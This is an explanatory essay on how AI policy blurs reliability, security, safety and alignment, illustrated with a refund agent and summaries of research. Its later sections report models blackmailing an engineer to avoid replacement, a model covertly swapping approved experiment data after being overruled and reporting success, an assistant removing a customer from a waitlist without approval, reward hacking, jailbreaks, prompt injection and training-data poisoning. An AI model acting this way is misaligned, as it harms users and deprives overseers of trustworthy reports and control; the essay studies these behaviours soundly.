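# How AI policy language confuses reliability, security and alignment

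## What reliability, security, safety and alignment mean

AI policy consists of the laws, technical standards, government guidance and company commitments that set conditions on how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Policy writers often use the same few adjectives, saying that AI systems should be reliable, robust, secure, safe and trustworthy. Engineers had given most of these words fairly exact and distinct meanings before anyone applied them to AI. A reliable system works consistently but can still be easy to attack, and a secure system can resist attackers while pursuing a goal its owners never wanted. Alignment, a newer term, is the match between what a system works towards and what people want from it.

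Confusion over these words is older than modern AI. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared how the power grid, nuclear power and telecommunications sectors define "security" and "safety", and found inconsistencies and overlaps. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes separate terms for engineers.

To see how these properties differ, suppose an online shop hands its refund requests to an AI agent, a program that runs on a language model and can take actions as well as write text. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent reads the order history and the shop's refund policy, then either sends the money or declines. The owner wants it to pay customers who have a fair claim and turn down the rest.

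### Reliability and robustness

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define reliability in two ways in *Trustworthiness* (2022), their vocabulary for information technology. For systems in general, it is the ability "to perform as required, without failure" over a stated period and under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, repeats this wording. The period may be calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, and the conditions include stress, environment and maintenance. For cybersecurity, reliability is the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee that writes ISO and IEC's AI standards, adopted this second definition in its AI terminology, according to *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a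 working page where its members collect definitions.

"As required", in the general definition, refers to a requirement that somebody set. If the shop requires a decision within two minutes and no payment after thirty days, an agent that meets both conditions on every request is reliable, even if the thirty-day rule is foolish. "Intended", in the cybersecurity definition, refers to the purpose behind the requirement, so it partly covers alignment. An agent that consistently did what nobody intended would fail the cybersecurity definition but could still pass the general one. The general definition is more useful for reading policy texts because it separates reliability from alignment.

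In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a system is robust if it can maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances". ISO/IEC took this definition from the AI committee and changed the original wording, "any circumstances". Read literally, "any" includes a message that a fraudster wrote to trick a refund agent, while "a variety" lets whoever runs the test choose the circumstances. A refund agent that can handle misspellings, angry customers and the Christmas rush is robust in the everyday sense. Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs designed to make the system fail, such as a receipt with white text on a white background that instructs the agent to approve the claim. When a document uses only the word "robust", readers often can't tell which sense its drafters meant.

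Evidence for one is poor evidence for the other. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a statistical reason. Accidents tend to recur at fairly stable rates, so a large sample of past cases gives a reasonable estimate of future ones. Attackers look for a weak point and then return to it. A failure that happens by chance once in a million times may happen every time for someone who can trigger it deliberately. Suppose the shop handles 50,000 requests a year, and one request in a million contains an odd phrase that makes the agent pay whatever the customer asks. This would happen by accident about once every twenty years on average, but a fraudster who discovered the phrase could use it repeatedly in a single afternoon. Security engineers therefore prefer to plan for the worst case.

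### Security and the dependability taxonomy

Security in computing is usually defined as confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a classic 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out how security relates to the other properties. The work goes back to a terminology committee that two professional bodies formed in 1980. It tries to join dependability research, which had covered only faults without malice, with security research, which had concentrated on confidentiality and given less attention to integrity and availability.

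The umbrella term is dependability, the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust. Avižienis and colleagues give it five attributes:

- availability, or readiness for correct service;
- reliability, or continuity of correct service;
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment;
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system;
- maintainability, the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.

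Security combines availability and integrity, both on this list, with confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. A secure system needs all three at once. In the shop, confidentiality fails when an outsider gets the agent to reveal customers' addresses, integrity fails when someone without the authority rewrites the refund policy, and availability fails when a flood of fake requests blocks real ones.

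Even here, definitions differ. ISO/IEC describe security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts "designed to cause harm or damage to a system". An employee who looks up a neighbour's orders out of curiosity intends no such harm, but has plainly breached confidentiality. ISO/IEC cover that case under a separate entry for information security, which comprises confidentiality, integrity and availability. Definitions of robustness also differ. Avižienis and colleagues define it as dependability in the face of external faults, which include intrusion attempts, so their definition already covers attacks.

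The taxonomy also distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service. A mistake in the shop's currency conversion is a fault, which stays dormant until the first order in yen arrives. The wrong amount in the agent's working record is then an error, and the service fails when that amount leaves the shop's account.

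Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, which the written specification may describe wrongly. A service can therefore comply with its specification and still fail. They call the cause a specification fault, and observe that people may recognise it only from its consequences and that such failures can be "subjective and disputable". This is the closest the taxonomy comes to alignment. If the owner writes "keep the cost of refunds down" and the agent turns away honest customers, the specification was at fault, and no test of compliance with it would have revealed the problem. The AI standards committee similarly warns that "verification" gives assurance only that a product conforms to its specification.

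### Safety, and whether alignment belongs to it

Definitions of safety differ in how strict they are. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the absence of catastrophic consequences. ISO/IEC say that a system should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. The older ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, notes that what is tolerable under the Guide depends on current social values, whereas engineers judge a system's security against a policy written by its owner. A wrongly refused refund of £40 is not catastrophic, but whether it is tolerable depends on how often it happens and to whom. The sense that fits most policy texts is the absence of unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment, whatever the cause.

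*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety means preventing a system from harming its environment, while security means preventing the environment, often an attacker, from harming the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* credits the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby with much the same distinction, and Qi and colleagues also adopt it.

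Alignment is the match between the objectives a system pursues and those that the people it should serve intend or endorse. Claims about alignment need to specify whose intentions are meant, because the shop's owner, its customers and the company that trained the model may want different things. Alignment is not among the fifteen characteristics of trustworthiness that ISO/IEC list, such as accountability and usability. The closest is controllability, which concerns whether people or other outside agents can intervene in a system's operation. A refund agent can be misaligned and still controllable, since staff may be able to halt it at any time if they notice that something is wrong.

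One of the main arguments in Khlaaf's report for the software security firm Trail of Bits is that alignment and safety are different things. In engineering, a system requirement translates what stakeholders need or intend into something the system must do. Khlaaf argues that requiring an AI system to act in accordance with human values is a special case of this, since those values are among the things stakeholders need or intend. Safety engineers instead start with the harm that a system could do *while meeting its requirements*, then add functions to make that harm rarer or less severe.

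Her example is a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car move into the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. From this, engineers might derive a safety requirement that forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car that always reaches the right lane has met the intent, even if it gets there by cutting in front of a motorcyclist. Because the car can create danger by carrying out its instructions, proof that it carries them out cannot show that it is safe. Khlaaf concludes that developers who equate alignment with safety "abdicate safety", and that alignment should not count even as a subset of safety.

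Suppose the refund agent's owner wants to stall every claim until the customer gives up. An agent that shares this objective is perfectly aligned with the owner, but customers lose money the shop owes them.

Many AI researchers treat alignment as part of safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and lists alignment with human values first among safety research areas. It includes misaligned objectives, along with software bugs and specification errors, among the ways a system can cause harm without anyone's malice.

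A defender of this view could answer that the passenger in the lane example never wanted to reach the turn regardless of the harm, and that a car that fully understood the passenger's intention would not need a separate rule about motorcyclists. Khlaaf anticipates a similar objection. She replies that even when the chosen values include preventing harm, complex systems produce unexpected harm from well-meant specifications, so somebody must still carry out a risk assessment. She adds that in machine learning, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. An owner may therefore specify exactly the right objective and still get a system that has learned a slightly different one.

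Khlaaf has the better case on evidence, because showing that a system is aligned does not show that it is safe. An agent with good aims can still misread a date, and calling it aligned leaves open whom it is aligned with. Her stronger claim, that alignment lies outside safety altogether, is largely about classification. Alignment belongs to safety in the sense that a system with the wrong objective can hurt people, and a hazard analysis that ignored this would be incomplete.

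Lin and colleagues also draw the border between safety and security differently, by intent. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes it, and a mismatch shows that noise has corrupted the message. The checksum does not protect against Eve, an eavesdropper who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Because Eve, unlike noise, can adapt to the defence, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to stop her.

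Classifying incidents by the direction of harm usually gives the same answer as classifying them by intent, but the two differ in cases that a regulator would care about. If a swindler gets the refund agent to write fake invoices for use against strangers, the incident is a safety matter by direction, because it harms people outside the shop's system and leaves the system itself unharmed. Lin and colleagues would call it security, because the misuse is deliberate. A burst pipe that floods the server room is a security matter by direction, because the environment has harmed the system, but a safety matter by intent, because there is no adversary. An agency with a mandate for "AI security" would therefore take on different incidents under each definition.

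### One property without another

Suppose the shop's written requirements are a decision within two minutes and fewer than one complaint per hundred decisions, under ordinary trading conditions. Below, "alignment" means alignment with an honest owner who wants fair claims paid.

| The agent has | It lacks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Security | It meets both targets month after month. Hidden text in a receipt makes it pay any sum. |
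| Reliability | Alignment | It meets both targets by refusing fair claims from customers who seldom complain. |
| Security | Reliability | No outsider can read its data, alter it or shut it down. The same claim succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday, and complaints pile up. |
| Security | Alignment | Nobody has tampered with it. Its training alone led it to prey on customers who seldom complain. |
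| Alignment | Reliability | It aims to pay every fair claim but misreads dates in long order histories, and misses the complaint target. |
| Alignment | Security | It aims to pay every fair claim. A caller who poses as a courier can get other customers' addresses out of it. |

The table shows only that the definitions permit each combination. Experiments are needed to find out how readily real systems fall into them. The properties can still depend on one another. Qi and colleagues point out that security is often a precondition of safety, because an attacker who takes over a system can use it to harm the people around it. Similarly, a fraudster who rewrites the agent's instructions may leave it pursuing an objective that the owner would reject.

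### Three forms of confusion

**Merged words** are single words that stand for several properties. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, making safety a part of reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same four and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. The *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) from Cisco, the network equipment company, does the reverse by including reliable behaviour in its definition of AI safety, along with alignment with human values, ethics, fairness and transparency. None of these definitions is careless. The agent-reliability paper has a separate question for each of its four dimensions, so readers can still keep the properties apart.

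Using "safety" without defining it can leave gaps in policy. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" rules and assume these will include defence against attackers. Policymakers from a field that distinguishes safety from security then write rules that cover only accidents, so security is left out, although nobody decided to exclude it.

**Bundled requirements** place several properties under one clause, heading or score. A supplier might rate the refund agent 98 out of 100 for consistency, 95 for coping with unusual requests and 47 for resistance to fraud, and advertise the average of 80. Bundling is harmless if the shop can see each figure and each property has its own pass mark. It is harmful when a strong result on one property can offset a weak result on another.

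**Substituted evidence** is proof of one property that someone accepts as proof of another. For example, the owner asks whether the agent treats customers fairly, the supplier provides a report showing that hired hackers failed to break in, and the owner signs. Even an excellent report of this kind doesn't show whether the agent treats customers fairly. This is the most harmful of the three confusions because a badly worded clause can still lead to the right tests, but when evidence is substituted, nobody runs the right test.

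Using the same term for different things makes the substitution easier. Khlaaf gives the example of "red teaming", which in cybersecurity means a staged attack that measures whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers have used the term for probing a language model to see what harmful output it produces, after which they adjust the model. That exercise explores safety and does not measure how ready the model is to withstand an adversary, but a buyer with a security background who reads that a model has passed red teaming could easily conclude that it does. Khlaaf warns that borrowing such terms without the rigour they imply can create a false sense of assurance.

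How much harm a confusion does depends partly on how binding the document that contains it is. A law binds everyone it covers, and regulators or courts can punish a breach. A technical standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to it. Under the EU's "presumption of conformity", authorities presume that a product meets a legal requirement if it meets the matching harmonised standard. Harmonised standards are those that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and that the EU's Official Journal cites. A certificate is an auditor's statement that a product or an organisation met some standard. The common management-system certificate covers an organisation's processes and involves no test of what a particular model does. A company policy is a promise that the company can rewrite, though legislators can make it more binding. Singhal notes that California now requires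 large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and comply with them, though the developers still choose the thresholds in those frameworks.

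## Can a reliable system be misaligned?

A refund agent can meet every target its owner set and still work towards something the owner would reject. The argument that this could happen in practice, and not only on paper, has three premises:

1. Testers measure reliability against a requirement that somebody wrote.
2. The requirement may misstate what people want.
3. Training may give a system an objective that matches the requirement only in the conditions that testers tried.

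If these premises hold, a reliability score alone cannot show that a system is aligned. The conclusion requires only one of premises 2 and 3, so anyone who disputes it has to rebut both.

### The argument from specification

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, because a reliable system is one that performs "as required". The cybersecurity definition mentions intended behaviour, but testing turns this into another requirement, because the tester must first find out what the owner intended and write it down.

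Premise 2 describes what the dependability taxonomy calls a specification fault. Machine learning makes such faults worse, because training pushes a model towards whatever scores well. Developers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way they did not mean to reward. The practice may be declining. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating makes a poor measure less dangerous, but doesn't correct it.

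In principle, a reliable system would also be aligned if its requirements were complete enough. If the shop's owner listed everything she cares about, including fair treatment of customers who never complain, an agent that met the whole list would be doing what she wants. This may work in practice for a thermostat. But for an agent that reads free text from strangers, nobody can tell when the list is complete, because people often discover an omission only after it has caused harm.

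The reply also does not address premise 3. Training rewards a model for meeting the requirement in a limited set of situations, where some other objective may work equally well. To close the gap, the owner would need a complete requirement and tests that covered every condition of use.

### Two systems with the same error

Some simple statistics show why consistency is a poor guide here. When a system's output is a number, its average squared error splits into two parts:

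mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average output and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between individual outputs and their own average. (A further term covers noise in the data, which is zero if the right answer is known exactly.)

Suppose a claim deserves £50 and two agents each process it many times. Agent A pays £48 half the time and £52 the other half. Its average payment is £50, so its bias is 0, and every payment is £2 away from that average, so its variance is 4. Agent B pays £48 every time, so its bias is 2 and its variance is 0. Both agents have the same error, since squared bias plus variance is 0² + 4 = 4 for A and 2² + 0 = 4 for B.

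System A fails a consistency test, which repeats the same claim and compares the results, while system B passes. Yet A's errors cancel out over many customers, while B's all favour the shop. A system can therefore perform consistently, as the EU AI Act requires of systems it classes as high-risk, and still always err in the same direction. A wrong objective would typically produce errors like B's, though an out-of-date exchange rate could too.

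Testers can measure variance by running the system again, but they need to know the right answer to measure bias. Someone who doesn't know what the customer deserves can still certify B as perfectly consistent. If a clerk typed £48 into the written requirement, B will also pass an accuracy test.

### The wrong goal from the right reward

The classic evidence for premise 3 comes from video games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal. It used agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good outcomes.

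In one game, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward, worth 10, only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to get there competently. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct throughout. But "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same moves on the training levels, so no number of runs on those levels could have shown which goal the agent had learned. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so it wasn't heading for the wall either.

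Agents learned other substitute goals in other games. One agent had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In another maze, an agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training. When they later outnumbered chests two to one, the agent went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless.

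Reliability testing could have caught the CoinRun agent's problem if the tests had included the changed levels, where the agent did badly. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure, and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to pursue the coin after further practice on the changed levels, without any information about rewards there. However, each remedy relied on someone already knowing that the coin's position mattered.

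### How much of a model's error is systematic

Those agents were small networks with a single task. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) adapted the bias and variance formula to language models' results on multiple-choice questions and programming tests. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so agent A would score 1 and agent B would score 0. The researchers generally sampled each question at least 30 times, using Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models.

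The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even on a single question, runs with longer-than-usual reasoning had less consistent errors than shorter runs, at about the same accuracy. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the trend was noisy and leaned towards inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

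If so, reliability testing would catch much of what goes wrong, because repeated runs are good at exposing inconsistent errors. Critics on the forum LessWrong were not persuaded. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can, so the pattern may reflect the questions rather than the models. This explanation fits the data, but the correlation remains. In replies to *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, members of the research team defended their findings but admitted that "coherence" was a confusing name, since it also suggests making few errors or acting steadily over a long task. They also accepted that they had overstated some implications for alignment, and revised their blog post.

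The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation for the specification argument. Most tasks had a definite right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none involved a seriously misstated objective. They divide bias into the gap between the intended objective and the training objective (premise 2) and the gap between the training objective and what the model does (premise 3). They worry that as models improve, variance and the second gap will shrink towards zero, and misstated objectives will account for most of the remaining error. Reliability would then be the weakest evidence of alignment when it was highest.

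### Blackmail and sabotage in simulated workplaces

Other researchers have looked directly for cases where models act against their operators' wishes. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known scenario, in which a model learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

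The researchers deliberately limited the models to failing or causing harm, and acknowledged that real workplaces usually offer other options. The rates therefore don't predict how often a deployed agent would blackmail anyone. But they do show that a model's good behavior in ordinary use is weak evidence of how it would behave under pressure, since the same models would normally refuse harmful requests.

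Some newer models do much better on these scenarios. *From 8B to Frontier* extended the blackmail test to 22 models, with 100 runs per condition, and also tested ten of them on leaking secrets and letting an executive die. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 misbehaved in at most 1% of runs in any of the three scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% of runs and leaked secrets in 97%. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, never blackmailed but leaked secrets in 49% of runs, so passing one scenario did not guarantee passing another. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no harmful action in 48 attempts at the blackmail and espionage scenarios, and calls for harder, less public tests.

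Whether a test is public matters because a model can learn the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train the misconduct out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three scenarios. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values.

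However, training on scenarios that resembled the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. This is an example of premise 3 in a commercial language model. Kutasov and colleagues got better results on a broader assessment by training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a task very unlike the test.

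A newer scenario, from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to showing a system that looks reliable while it defies its operators. A model works as a research agent in a fictional AI laboratory, where the project lead has overruled its objection to an experiment. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the approved data with a file of zeros, so that the experiment ran without changing anything. It then reported that the job had completed successfully with no operational errors. This was literally true, since training had been stable and the job had finished normally. The model disclosed the swap only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

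Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once in 20 runs. Ten other models never intervened covertly in 200 runs, although they often blocked or altered the job openly. Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models on these figures. They had refined the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 12 of its 20 runs the model wrote that it might be in a test.

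### What agent reliability metrics leave out

Could a better reliability test detect this kind of conduct? *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the most detailed recent attempt to measure how reliable agents are, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and on simulated customer service that included refunds. It ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Later models were much more accurate than earlier ones but only slightly more reliable.

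An agent can score well on outcome consistency, one of the twelve metrics, and still be misaligned. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model that blackmails in 96% of runs scores about 0.85, whether the tester counts blackmail as success or as failure. The robustness metrics divide success in altered conditions by success in normal ones, so an agent that succeeds 10% of the time in both gets the maximum score.

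The researchers deliberately chose measures that were independent of accuracy, which existing benchmarks already report. They also left out attacks and value alignment, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues goals its user does not share. Their safety metrics come closer to alignment, because they measure how often an agent breaks rules such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and how serious the breaches are. But a language model judges these breaches against a list that people wrote beforehand, so unlisted harm does not count. The researchers keep safety out of the overall score so that a good average cannot hide a rare disaster.

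The same tests illustrate the converse, a system that has the right objective but often fails. The most common breach in customer service was a wrong charge or refund, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of exact arithmetic. An agent that tries to pay the correct amount but miscalculates has a reliability problem, and its mistake doesn't suggest that it has the wrong objective.

Hägele and colleagues produced a purer example when they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned the right destination before they could reach it consistently. Averaging can reduce this inconsistency. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. A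 shop could likewise have its agent calculate each refund several times and pay the average, but this wouldn't help a customer whom agent B had short-changed.

### What reliability adds to a case for alignment

Evidence of reliability can still help show that a system is aligned, partly because random variation hides systematic error. If agent B always pays £48 when the correct amount is £50, a single payment reveals the shortfall. If its payments also varied by about £10 either way, the average of 100 payments would still be uncertain by about £1, and the £2 shortfall would only just begin to stand out. Erratic behaviour therefore makes it hard to show either that a system is aligned or that it is misaligned.

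Repeated runs also limit how common a bad behaviour can be, though often only loosely. If a model commits no covert sabotage in 20 runs, the 95% interval that Lynch and colleagues use still includes true rates of up to about 16%. With 100 clean runs, the upper limit drops to about 4%. Both figures apply only to the scenario tested.

The choice of conditions matters more than the number of runs. A thousand perfect runs of CoinRun with the coin at the far right are no evidence that the agent is pursuing the coin, but a few runs with the coin in the middle would be strong evidence either way. Reliability across varied conditions supports a claim of alignment to the extent that an agent pursuing a likely substitute for the intended objective would act differently in those conditions. A test of the refund agent would therefore include fair claims from customers who seldom complain, to check whether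 the agent pays them.

Even well-chosen test conditions are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. *From 8B to Frontier* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test and declined to take part. Its perfect record in that scenario may reflect sound values, or it may partly reflect an ability to recognize tests, and more runs of the same scenario could not show which.

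## Is misalignment a security problem?

Suppose the refund agent pays £900 to someone who never bought anything. Whether this was a security failure depends on who or what caused the payment. A security failure involves an adversary, someone who deliberately gets a system to do something they have no authority to make it do. Misalignment can cause the same payment without an adversary, if training left the agent with the wrong objective.

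In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) applies much the same test, calling a problem a safety issue if none of the parties is malicious and a security issue if at least one is. The two can be hard to tell apart. Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests, which encourages honest users to try again with a more persuasive prompt, such as a claim that they will lose their job without an answer. An attacker might type the same words. Qi and colleagues describe a similarly unclear case, in which casual users provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun.

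### Four hard cases

In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that a model breaks its developer's rules. This is a security failure because the user has permission to use the model but not to change its rules. Qi and colleagues argue that breaking the guardrail is a security failure even when the model's advice is useless, because the guardrail is itself a critical property of the system. They are responding to some critics who see little to worry about because the bomb-making advice from jailbroken models is naive and impractical. Studying jailbreaks now also prepares developers for models whose answers would be dangerous.

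Whether a jailbreak also reveals misalignment depends on what "alignment" means. Rescorla uses the word for training a model to refuse problematic requests, so a jailbreak defeats alignment by definition. If alignment means the match between a model's objectives and its developer's, the answer is less clear, because a successful jailbreak alone doesn't show whether the prompt tricked the model or the model was never strongly disposed to follow the rules.

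Prompt injection is easier to classify. An honest user sends an agent to read a web page or an email, and hidden text there redirects the agent. The person who wrote that text has no authority over the agent, so this is a security failure even if the agent is trying to serve its user throughout. Language models are vulnerable because they receive the user's instructions and the material to be processed as a single stream, and the markers between them do not reliably stop the model from treating the material as instructions.

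Rescorla reports that nobody knows a robust defence against prompt injection. Some designs assume that an attacker will take over the model, so they restrict what the model can do afterwards. These restrictions can stop a hijacked agent from forwarding private emails, but they can't stop an agent that reviews papers from giving a bad paper a good review, because writing reviews is its job. A researcher has already found hidden text in 18 academic papers, including demands for positive reviews.

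When training data is poisoned, the security failure and the misalignment happen at different times. An attacker breaches the data's integrity by planting material in it, and one successful attack that Rescorla cites needed only 250 examples. The trained model may later pursue an objective its developer never intended, with no attacker present. If the same material had entered the data by accident, the model would be identical, but there would have been no security failure. Examining the model alone therefore could not show whether there had been an attack.

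In the last case, an agent misuses its access although nobody has compromised it. In August 2026 an AI assistant in Australia altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, linked the incident to the risks of "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour". The assistant was misaligned with its user because it got the classes in a way the user had not intended. It also manipulated the gym's records without authorisation, which is a security matter for the gym even though no person meant to cause it.

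Rescorla describes an incident in which an AI agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on AI safety and alignment. Rescorla classes this as a safety issue because nobody was malicious. An agency that defined security by damage to data, whoever caused it, would class it as a security issue.

### Attacks on aligned models

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that alignment training could fail under attack. They tried to make chatbots produce toxic language using two of the best automated text attacks then available. Neither attack succeeded more than about 8% of the time against Vicuna, a model whose makers had trained it to avoid such language. The stronger attack succeeded in up to 61% of attempts against LLaMA, the related model without that training.

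The attacks' failure against Vicuna could have meant that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out, the researchers built test cases with known solutions. They searched by brute force for short inputs that made an older model, GPT-2, produce a rare word, then checked whether the attacks could find any such input. The stronger attack solved 11% of these cases, and 31% when it could alter ten times as much text. Since it usually missed solutions known to exist, its failure against Vicuna was poor evidence that the model was safe from attack.

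Models that accepted images were much easier to break. Carlini and colleagues adjusted the pixels of a picture to make every such model they tested produce toxic text of their choosing, and succeeded in 100% of attempts. They conjectured that better text attacks would eventually work on text-only models too.

In 2024, Qi and colleagues wrote that jailbreaks easily got around existing alignment training. In July 2026, Rescorla called the guardrails on company-hosted models "modestly effective" and described a continuing arms race. Guardrails on open-weight models are weaker still because anyone can download these models and train them further. Users can reverse the refusal training with little loss of the model's ability.

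Alignment training reduces accidental harm even where a determined attacker can defeat it, so Qi and colleagues recommend judging it separately for ordinary users and for attackers. A jailbreak test of the refund agent measures only how well its rules hold under pressure, so it can't show what the agent does for ordinary customers.

### Emergent misalignment

Conversely, a model can keep refusing dangerous requests but give malicious answers to innocent ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts how Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues found this by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised dataset, in this case 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with a security flaw. Nothing in the data identified the code as insecure.

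The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But it also praised the Nazis and, when asked for philosophical thoughts, said that AI should enslave humans. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow task produced bad behaviour in unrelated areas.

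The experiment involved no adversary, although an attacker could exploit the effect. A careless engineer who fine-tuned a model on flawed code might cause the same change as a saboteur who chose the code on purpose. Under the adversary test, only the sabotage would count as a security failure. But the remedy for the engineer's employer would be much the same in both cases: checking the data before training and the model's general behaviour afterwards.

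Later experiments produced the same effect with other training data. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and the models gave malicious answers 40% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used the same three subjects and found rates of 26.8% for medicine, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports on 168 questions outside the training subject.

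These percentages depend heavily on the model and the questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Their score is the share of the possible worsening that occurred:

(rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

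If a model deceived in 60% of answers before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, its score for deception would be 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to size. The researchers suggest that Qwen3.8-27B may have scored so low because their fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. But comparison models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely changed, so the bad training answers caused most of the effect.

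The eight test questions that Betley's team introduced can miss a problem entirely. After training on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions, but their average score for discrimination had risen by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues found that deception increased in every model, and that the questions were particularly poor at predicting it.

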